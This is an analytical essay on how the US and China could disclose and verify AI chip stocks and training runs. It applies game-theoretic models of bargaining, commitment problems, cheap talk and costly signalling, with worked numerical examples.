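# Verifying AI compute and training disclosures between rival states

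## What states disclose about AI compute and training

States have long exchanged information about missiles, troops and nuclear material, but they have barely begun to do so about the chips, data centres and training runs behind their AI programmes. Such disclosure mainly concerns the United States and China, where most of the world's AI computing power is located. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

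Each government sees part of the other's AI programme, some of it through public statements. Chinese officials have announced a national total for "intelligent computing capacity" every quarter in 2026. The latest, reported by Xinhua's 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier (one EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations a second). American companies also publish figures. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rival can learn from such figures how fast a programme is growing, but not what anyone is training.

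### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Analysts usually compare AI chips with the H100, which the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. They convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

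Operators install thousands of AI chips in a data centre, with fast connections that let many chips work on one task. Data centres vary widely in size. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI examined, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts.

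"Compute" means the chips, buildings and power supplies used for AI, and also the amount of calculation they do. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A FLOP count is a total, like kilometres travelled, while FLOPS or FLOP/s is a speed. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look so similar.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, they run a model over huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question or operate software. CAICT, a Chinese research institute for information technology, explains in its report *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large model from scratch requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end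 chips, while much smaller centres can handle inference and the training of small models.

Compute is a useful measure of an AI programme partly because the alternatives are worse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space. Chips are countable physical objects housed in large buildings, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. Electricity is also measurable, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has far too many other uses. Compute is also a fairly good indicator of a programme's ambition. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

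A state's stock of compute is only a rough measure of its AI capability. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of FLOP, so two states with equal stocks may have models that differ greatly in capability. Rated speed can also misrepresent how useful a chip is. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power and a great deal of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts as only some 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. For Huawei's chips, rated speed may instead overstate performance, since Epoch AI cautions that it may not reflect performance in practice.

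### Converting chips and days into FLOP

The number of chips, the speed each one actually achieves, and the time they run together determine the size of a training run.

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but chips in large runs average less because they wait for data and for each other. If they achieve 40% of their peak, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

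The same sum with other inputs gives these durations:

| H100 chips | Days at 40% of peak | Days at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,447 | 1,929 |
| 50,000 | 289 | 386 |
| 100,000 | 145 | 193 |
| 200,000 | 72 | 96 |
| 500,000 | 29 | 39 |

The 145-day estimate rests on several assumptions. It uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is rated about twice as fast at 8 bits, so a developer who could train that way at the same 40% would need about half the time. The 40% is a round assumption, not a measurement of a particular run. The estimate also assumes that all the chips work on one run throughout, with no long stoppages. A developer could instead use fewer chips for more days, or more chips for fewer days, or, as Epoch AI observes, distribute a run over several clusters. An outsider who knows only the number of chips at one site can therefore work out little more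 than the shortest time that site would need to finish a given run.

A chip count can also be converted into electricity use. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them are rated at about 70 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the run above needs about 140 megawatts for five months. Satellite images and power records can serve as evidence partly because the load is so large.

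The Grok 4 figure will go out of date as training runs grow. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run a year later would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s two years. The figure is also inexact. Companies rarely publish the size of their runs, and Epoch AI labels many of its estimates "speculative". For example, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a publicly sold model from the American company Anthropic, took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It based this on a remark about the training cost and gave a plausible range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold spread.

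### Stock, use, plans and aims

A government may not know how much compute a rival has, how the rival is using it, how it plans to use it, or what those plans are meant to achieve. Measures that reveal one of these can leave the others unknown.

A country's stock of AI chips is hard to establish, even for a single date. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the chips China could have obtained by every route and estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. About a million of the 2.8 million are chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and ChinaTalk considers this the most uncertain part of its count. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips also spans a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million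 H100-equivalents through 2025.

China's official total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS (a PFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the number format as 16-bit. By the conversion above, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million without the rented chips. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because ChinaTalk converts by 8-bit speed and it is unclear whether the official count includes smuggled chips.

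Rented chips also make a state's stock harder to define. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in Malaysia, it is unclear whose stock those chips belong to. Within the US, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. States could honestly report different totals depending on whether they count chips by owner, user or territory.

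A figure for compute stock also goes out of date quickly. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) put the Chinese total at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026. Six months later the total was 2,592 EFLOPS, so the March figure was by then more than a quarter too low.

The current use of a cluster is also a fact, but it can change overnight. An operator can switch a large cluster from inference to training by loading different software and reducing service to some customers, without moving any chips. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of that year. Half of that, pooled on one task, could have finished a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 17 days. But research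 compute isn't necessarily pooled this way, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival therefore couldn't determine the size of the next model even from a truthful figure for research compute.

National totals are even harder to interpret. Running at 40% of peak, China's entire chip stock of September 2026 could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under six days if it were all used for a single training run. Nobody can do that, because the chips are spread across dozens of large sites and many small ones, and most are in use for other work. China's industry ministry put the overall utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4% in June, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), without separating training from inference. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together used less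 than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rise in a country's total may therefore reflect a bigger frontier model or more computing for other uses, such as chatbots and advertising.

Some disclosures concern plans for future compute and training. Liu Wenqiang, an official at a Chinese research centre for the information industry, forecast that China's total computing power would approach 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, with 85% of it going to inference, Interfax reported. Some parts of a plan, such as a power line or a half-built data centre, are hard to reverse, but a developer can double or drop a planned training run in an afternoon. A state's honest description of its plans can therefore be wrong within days.

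A state's aims are the hardest thing to verify. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that preventing war might require credible evidence that a state is not using civilian AI resources for military purposes, or that it is not building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A medical model and a weapons model may use identical chips. Evidence about how the chips are used can make some aims less plausible, but a government's aims can change with its leader or its fears, and no instrument measures them in advance.

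An inspector could in principle check a government's statements about its current stock of compute and how it is using it, because these are either true or false today. A statement about plans or aims can be true when the government makes it and false a week later, without anyone having lied.

### The terms of an exchange

A disclosure is any information that one state gives another about its AI programme, whether or not anyone checks it. China's quarterly total is a disclosure because the US government can read it. China chose its form and what to count.

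A declaration is a disclosure in an agreed form. For example, two states might agree to give each other a list every January of all data centres with more than 10,000 AI chips and all training runs above 10^26 FLOP in the past year. For each data centre, the list would give the location, the owner and the number of chips of each type. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use, and regard declarations of use as much more sensitive. Declarations of use would include model weights and training code, which a rival could exploit directly, so they propose that states submit them through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

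Verification is how one state checks whether another's declaration is true. Inspectors might visit a declared data centre, count the chips in a random sample of racks and compare the count with the declaration.

A declaration must be both correct and complete. It is correct if everything in it is true, so a site listed with 100,000 chips has that many. It is complete if it omits nothing that it should include, such as a second site of the same size in another province. A visit to the first site can establish whether its entry is correct without revealing whether the second site exists. Baker and colleagues add that a state can make its declaration incomplete either by hiding a cluster or by declaring the cluster and concealing some of what it runs there.

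A state may omit something from a declaration unintentionally. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. A government that lacks such figures for its own territory would struggle to give a complete declaration even if it tried. A declaration can also be correct and complete and still reveal that the state has broken a rule.

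A confidence-building measure is a modest step, often voluntary and lightly checked, that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes one example, a channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. The channel doesn't require either country to disclose any of its chips, but it might help if an AI agent from one country broke into a computer network in the other and the victim had to decide quickly whether this was an attack.

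States have reasons to keep most of this information secret. Harack cites the fear that rivals will find and exploit weaknesses in industrial or military systems. Companies also fear losing trade secrets. Any exchange in the near future will therefore be incomplete, and each side will receive some statements it cannot test. Can incomplete and partly unchecked disclosure still leave both sides safer than no disclosure?

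## Finding out whether missing information drives the rivalry

Exchanging information can ease a rivalry only if missing information is part of its cause. Political scientists can test for this with a method they developed to explain wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments that both know war is destructive would fight one when they could agree on terms and avoid the damage.

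### Why a costly conflict needs explaining

Fearon's argument begins with two states, A and B, that dispute something they could divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c(A) and c(B), measured in the same units. Fighting is then worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B. Both sides do better with a peaceful division whenever A's share lies between p − c(A) and p + c(B). The width of this bargaining range is c(A) + c(B), so the range exists whenever fighting costs either side anything. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with a split of $40 and $60.

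An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find a bargain in the range, or couldn't rely on one. Neither a clash of interests nor the absence of a world government does this.

One explanation is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. If both people in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80 and no split satisfies them both. They could in principle compare what they know and reach a common estimate, but each wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate, or sometimes to conceal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but Fearon argues that it couldn't correct the Russian mistake. The Russians had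 no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining convincingly how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Both states may prefer some bargain to fighting, but if one will later have a reason to break the bargain and nobody can enforce it, the other may choose to fight now.

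Fearon is less convinced by another explanation, that some stakes are indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other matters, or even draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation. Both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds as the war, since each would have the same chance of the throne without the damage of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the draw.

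### An offer made in ignorance

This example uses invented numbers. A and B must divide a prize of 1, and in a contest over it each would lose 0.1, whoever won. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A doesn't. A would win a contest with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses it, the contest begins.

On average, a weak B would get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a contest and a strong B 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Assume that B accepts any offer at least as good as that. A can offer B 0.5, which both types accept, and keep 0.5 for certain. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. A then keeps 0.8 if B is weak, but if B is strong A ends up in a contest worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If A thinks that B is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth

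0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.8 − 0.5q

This is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6, so A will gamble on the low offer even if it thinks B is somewhat more likely to be strong than weak.

| Probability that B is strong | Value to A of offering 0.5 | Value to A of offering 0.2 | Value to A if it knew B's type | Chance of a contest if A doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 20% |
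| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | none |

If A knew B's type, it would offer 0.2 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one, and no contest would take place. When q is below 0.6, this avoids contests that would each waste a combined 0.2 for the two sides. When q is above 0.6, A already makes the safe offer, so there are no contests to prevent, and knowing B's type only lets A cut a weak B's share from 0.5 to 0.2.

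A weak B therefore has good reason to pretend to be strong. A strong B also gains nothing by proving its strength, because A would offer it 0.5, the same as a contest is worth to it. This result assumes that only A can make an offer. Still, a government that asks its rival for information should expect to share the savings.

### The same rivals when one of them is growing

Now suppose that neither side has any secrets. Both know that B is weak today and will be strong tomorrow, when they will divide the prize. If A waits, B will accept no less than 0.5, so A can keep at most 0.5. If A forces a contest today, it wins with probability 0.7 and the contest is worth 0.6 to A, so A fights.

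Both sides know they could expect more than they would get by fighting today if B promised to take only 0.3 tomorrow and kept its promise. A would get 0.7 instead of 0.6, and B would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But by tomorrow B will be able to get 0.5 by fighting, so it will have no reason to settle for 0.3. Full disclosure doesn't help, because A already knows how strong B will become and attacks for that reason.

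Powell derives the general condition, which is that fully informed rivals can end up fighting if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. In the example, the value of fighting to B rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, which exceeds today's surplus of 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2.

As Fearon points out, a declining state like A fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than an attack by B. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia, whose army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Germany's ally Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

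If today's share counts as well as tomorrow's, B may be able to prevent a fight by giving A more today. Suppose that a new prize of 1 arrives every year, that B is strong from the second year on, and that the winner of a contest takes all the prizes still to come. Over two years, fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. Waiting could give A up to 1.5, the whole first prize and half of the second, so B can offer A enough to make it wait. Over three years, fighting is worth 2.0, but waiting is worth at most 1.9 because a strong B would insist on 1.1 of the last two prizes. A again prefers to fight, because the winner now takes more future prizes.

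Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) reach a related result in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. In their model, a side that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow, so the advantage from winning compounds. Settling means sharing what is available now and giving up the chance of that advantage. War can therefore break out even when both sides have short-run reasons to settle and neither is mistaken about anything. In the model, war becomes more likely the more the future matters.

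Better information can even bring a war closer. In Powell's example, British leaders in the 1930s didn't know how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By 1939 they knew more about his aims and had concluded that satisfying him would take more than they were willing to give.

### Which fears about AI would survive full information

One can sort the fears about AI by asking which would remain if both governments knew everything about each other's current programmes.

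If the missing information were supplied, a state's fear that its rival has a hidden lead would mostly disappear, or the state would learn that the lead is real. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, notes that outsiders can estimate data centre capacity from satellite images and public sources, but find it much harder to learn what algorithms a data centre is running or what the resulting models can do. The essay predicts that this will get harder as developers keep their best models for internal use. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a state could hide how close it was to superintelligence, because its energy use, supply chains, buildings and researchers would give it away. These traces are better evidence of a project's size than of its success. The same is true of a declaration of chips, which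 would mostly refine an estimate that a rival can already make.

Disclosure is less able to settle the fear of a sudden breakout. A government that learns its rival has begun a training run ten times larger than any before has a warning, but it doesn't learn what the finished model will be able to do, because the developer can't be sure of that either. Two governments with the same facts about the run could still disagree about how much it matters. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning in a complex world, and suspects that these limits may cause more disputes about relative strength than secrets do. He argues that if hidden strength were the main cause, governments should lower their estimates of their chances of victory when an opponent bargains hard, and he knew of no clear case in which one had done so.

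Full information would do the least to address the risk that a dominant state misuses its power. Katzke and Futerman consider what would follow if superintelligence gave the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require undermining other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such a state could break any promise it had made along the way. The LessWrong essay puts the chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than 50%, though this is a personal judgement. On this view, rivals could accept another state's superintelligence if they had a guarantee about its use, and sharing the resulting wealth would be better for everyone than a nuclear war. A sincere statement of good intentions isn't such a guarantee, because the intentions can change while the power remains. Candour may also alarm rivals. Katzke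 and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and knowing that he meant it would hardly reassure officials in Beijing.

Whether missing information drives the rivalry depends on how fast AI capability grows. Katzke and Futerman assume that AI would give a decisive advantage because they are criticising people who want the US to race for it. But they acknowledge that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. Power might then never shift by more than Powell's surplus in any one period, and the commitment problem would be much smaller. A government that expects gradual progress can therefore hope to gain more from exchanging information than one that expects a sudden leap.

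The fear of a preventive attack comes from the other fears. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyber weapons or a limited conventional strike. Better information could prevent the attack if the state is wrong about the project, but it removes none of the state's reasons for attacking if the state is right.

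### When uncertainty makes a commitment problem worse

The best reason to think disclosure can help with commitment problems is that it might prevent a mistaken attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, not from economic growth that would happen anyway. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters it. If the rival might miss the investment, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and confront the rival with the result. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

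Using the same numbers as above, suppose that B is weak today but can secretly arm to become strong, and that A must make its offer tomorrow without knowing whether B did. A contest today is worth 0.6 to A. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is arming, waiting is worth only 0.55, by the same calculation as in the first example. A therefore attacks, and half the time B wasn't arming. Attacking is better for A than waiting whenever A thinks the chance that B is arming is above 40%.

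If A could see what B was doing, it would leave an innocent B alone and keep 0.8 tomorrow. B would also lose its motive to arm, because arming in plain view would bring on a contest worth 0.2 to B. B would get the same 0.2 tomorrow without arming, and would not have to pay for weapons.

AI programmes partly resemble the case Debs and Monteiro describe, because chips and training runs are deliberate investments. Improvements in algorithms fit it less well, because they need no new buildings and may come unplanned. The peace they describe also depends on a threat of war, which a government may not be willing to carry out against a nuclear power.

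Evidence of restraint could help without any such threat if each state would gladly hold back as long as the other did too. Katzke and Futerman see the race this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that this holds under some assumptions, but that under others both states race because they fear a rival's first-mover advantage.

A rising state can also reduce the commitment problem itself by limiting its own strength. Fearon notes that the state may gain from this, because it can spare it an attack. In the example of the growing B, suppose that B stopped growing when A's chance of winning had fallen to 0.55 instead of 0.4. A could then keep 0.65 by waiting, which is more than the 0.6 it would get by fighting today, and B would receive 0.35 instead of 0.2. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on chips or on the size of training runs. Such a limit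 is easier to test than a promise about how a state will use its future power. But A would have to know that B had really stopped, and B's word wouldn't be enough, since B would give the same assurance if it meant to keep growing.

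## Judging what an unverified statement is worth

If B merely tells A that it has stopped growing, its statement is what game theorists call cheap talk. B gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and A can't check it. A may still learn something from it, but how much depends on what B wants A to believe.

### Why free claims are vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows a number and a listener who acts on the speaker's report. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the number, and that the report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

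For example, suppose A thinks that B has between 0 and 10 million H100-equivalents, with every value equally likely, and wants an accurate estimate for its own planning. B would like A's estimate to be half a million too high, perhaps to get better terms in a negotiation, but not much higher than that, because a larger error might provoke A into a build-up. If A took exact figures at face value, B would add half a million to the truth. A would expect this and subtract half a million, so B would add a million instead, and soon A would learn nothing from B's exact figures.

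Rough descriptions can survive. Suppose that "small" means less than 1.33 million, "medium" means 1.33 to 4.67 million and "large" means anything above that. A takes the middle of each range as its estimate, which gives 0.67, 3 and 7.33 million. If B has 1 million, it wants A to believe 1.5 million. Saying "medium" would put A's estimate 1.5 million above what B wants, while "small" puts it only 0.83 million below, so B tells the truth. The more B wants to exaggerate, the fewer descriptions A can believe:

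| Overestimate that B wants | Largest number of credible descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 7 |
| 0.5 million | 3 |
| 1 million | 2 |
| 2.5 million or more | 1, so A learns nothing |

Sobel and Crawford's theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and had to repair it.

In the offer example from the previous section, A learns nothing when B merely claims to be strong, because a weak B would make the same claim. The two sides' interests overlap more after an accident. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into American networks and the Chinese government feared that the US would mistake this for an attack, it would have good reason to report accurately which networks the agent had entered, but less reason to be accurate about whose negligence let the agent out.

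*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a result by the economist Battaglini that it is possible to learn everything informed speakers know when several of them report on several issues at once. A government might therefore learn more by comparing what a rival's ministries, chip makers and cloud companies say than by listening to any one of them. This wouldn't work if the rival government dictated all the answers.

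A statement that is easy to make can also be informative because of the reaction it provokes. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that making a threat is dangerous because it changes how others see the threatening state's intentions, so a state that threatens anyway is more likely to mean it. For example, a government that vows to match its rival's next training run at any price risks tighter export controls, which an indifferent government would have little reason to do. That danger can also keep determined states quiet. In some outcomes of Trager's model, war breaks out because a determined state never revealed its determination.

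### Paying to be believed

A state can make a claim more credible by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, that a bluffer would not. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to do this. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty, typically imposed by voters at home, that they will suffer only if they break their word. Or they can sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover whatever happens.

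A president would tie her hands by promising on television that no company in her country will train a model above 10^27 FLOP before the next election, because voters could punish her for a breach. But they would have to discover the breach and care about it. She would face no penalty for a training run that nobody noticed, so even a public promise like this requires some way for outsiders to detect violations.

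A government might pay billions for a data centre to convince a rival that it intends to keep up in AI. This is a sunk cost, which a government that cared little about keeping up would be less willing to pay. But the data centre is also useful. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes the same point about mobilising troops, which costs money immediately and also improves the chance of winning a war. In his model of such mixed signals, bluffing becomes possible again.

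Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff and that his model doesn't explain why.

### Building trust in small steps

Costly signals can also reassure a rival. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with these payoffs:

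| Outcome for a state | If the state is benign | If the state is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Hostile and non-hostile states lose equally when the other side exploits them, but only a hostile state prefers exploiting its rival to cooperating with it. The two states deal with each other twice, first over something minor and then over something important, and each sees what the other did the first time. For AI, the first step might be for each side to stop training at two named clusters for a month, and the second a much larger pause.

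If the first step is trivial, a hostile state will cooperate too, hoping to cheat in the second. If the stakes are too high, a benign state won't dare to cooperate. Suppose each side thinks there is a 20% chance the other is benign, and the first step's payoffs are a fraction s of those in the table. For a benign state, cooperating at first is worth 0.4 − 0.4s over both rounds and refusing is worth 0.2s, so it cooperates if s is below about 0.67. For a hostile state, pretending to be benign is worth 0.4 − 0.6s and refusing is worth 0.4s, so it refuses if s is above 0.4. If the first step has between 40% and about 67% of the stakes of the second, benign states will therefore cooperate and hostile ones will refuse.

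At 10% trust, the first step must carry between 20% and 25% of the stakes. A suitable first step always exists in theory, but when trust is low the states have to choose its size precisely, and nobody knows the payoffs of an AI pause to within a few percent.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on laboratory subjects. As predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, and many pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also did more harm than predicted. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the results are a reason to expect slow progress from small steps between states that deeply distrust each other.

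### Claims that come with evidence

A state can sometimes prove what it says. In this case, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. The economists Grossman and Milgrom began to study it in 1981, and Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with cheap talk.

Under these rules, silence is a sign that a state is hiding something unfavorable. Suppose again that B has between 0 and 10 million H100-equivalents, but now wants to look as strong as possible and can show A its chips. If only states with more than 5 million showed them, A would assume that a silent state had 2.5 million on average. A state with 4 million would then do better by showing its chips. Once every state above 2.5 million did so, A would lower its estimate for silent states to 1.25 million, and more states would show their chips. This would continue until only a state with no chips had nothing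 to gain by showing what it has.

This argument fails if a state may have an innocent reason for silence, such as fear of attack, its companies' trade secrets or ignorance of its own total. Suppose that 30% of states, regardless of their strength, can't disclose for such reasons. A then can't assume the worst about a silent state, and weaker states can hide among those with an innocent reason. In the example, states that could disclose but have less than about 3.5 million stay silent, and A estimates that a silent state has about 3.5 million. If only 10% had an innocent reason, both figures would fall to 2.4 million.

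Two governments can therefore learn more from each other's silence if they first remove some of the excuses for it. For instance, if they agreed to exchange totals by province instead of addresses, a state that still refused would find it harder to cite security as its reason.

### How good a check has to be

Few claims about AI programmes come with complete proof, but an imperfect check can be enough to change a rival's decision. In the offer example, A offers B 0.5 only if it thinks the probability that B is strong is at least 0.6. Otherwise it offers 0.2 and risks a contest. Suppose now that B claims to be strong whether or not it is, and that A can check the claim. The check never wrongly rejects a strong B, and it exposes a share d of weak ones. If A started with a belief of q that B is strong, Bayes' rule gives its belief after the claim has survived the check:

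q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − d))

Without a check, d is 0 and the belief stays at q, so the claim is worth nothing.

If 30 of 60 possible rivals are strong, q is 0.5. All 60 claim to be strong. If the check exposes a third of the 30 bluffers, 50 claims remain, and 30 of those are true. A's belief that its rival is strong then rises to 30/50 = 0.6, just enough for A to make the safe offer.

If A starts out more sceptical, it needs a better check. With a starting belief of 0.3, A expects 30 out of 100 rivals to be strong and 70 to be bluffing. The check has to expose 50 of the 70 bluffers, or about 71%, for true claims to make up 60% of those that pass. A check that exposed only half of the bluffers would raise A's belief to 0.46, and A would still make the low offer.

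| A's starting belief that B is strong | Share of bluffs the check must expose |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.6 | none |

Once the check is good enough, A makes the safe offer to every B that passes and the low offer to every B that fails. Every B accepts, so there is no contest. With a starting belief of 0.5, this cuts the chance of a contest from 50% to zero.

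But if the check barely meets the minimum, A can expect only 0.55, the same as from gambling on the low offer, and the whole saving goes to weak rivals whose bluffs succeed. If the check exposed 80% of bluffs, A could expect 0.62, and with a perfect check 0.65. A therefore has a reason to pay for a better check than the minimum, and it can use some of the gain to reward a strong B for allowing it.

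These thresholds assume that every weak B bluffs. If a failed bluff carried a penalty, such as the loss of a trade concession, some weak states would stop bluffing and a less thorough check would be enough. Real checks also raise false alarms, which make them less useful than the table suggests.

### Overstating and understating

A government may overstate its compute to deter a rival or get better terms from that rival. It may also understate its compute to avoid tighter export controls, keep its rival from speeding up, or escape a preventive attack.

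A can expose an overstatement by asking to see the chips. If B claims to have three million but can show only two million, the claim fails. B might try to show the same chips twice in different places, but it still has to find chips to show.

An understatement is much harder to expose, because the chips A has seen establish a minimum for B's stock but no maximum. For the same reason, the argument about silence works only for states that want to look strong. A state with a small stock can't prove it has no more by showing A one building after another, unless A can also check everywhere else.

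The Bayes arithmetic is the same whether B is hiding a programme or boasting of one it doesn't have. In the earlier example of secret arming, A attacked if it put the chance that B was arming above 40%. If A starts at 50%, a search that finds nothing is enough to make it wait, provided the search would detect a third of secret programmes. If A starts at 70%, the search must be able to detect 71% of them. But A may be able to expose a third of boasts with only a few visits to places B has named, while finding a third of hidden programmes requires searching enough of the places B hasn't named.

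A reader who knows whether a state wants to overstate or understate its compute can at least correct for it, but the state's motive is often unclear. Chinese officials may want their quarterly total to look large, to impress investors and show that export controls have failed. They may also want to leave out smuggled chips, because admitting to them could bring stricter enforcement. An American analyst who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell whether to adjust the published figure up or down.

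### What a leading state can show about its aims

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the US could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival. They adapt Fearon's signalling model, in which leaders want to show that they will fight, to a leader that wants to show it is harmless.

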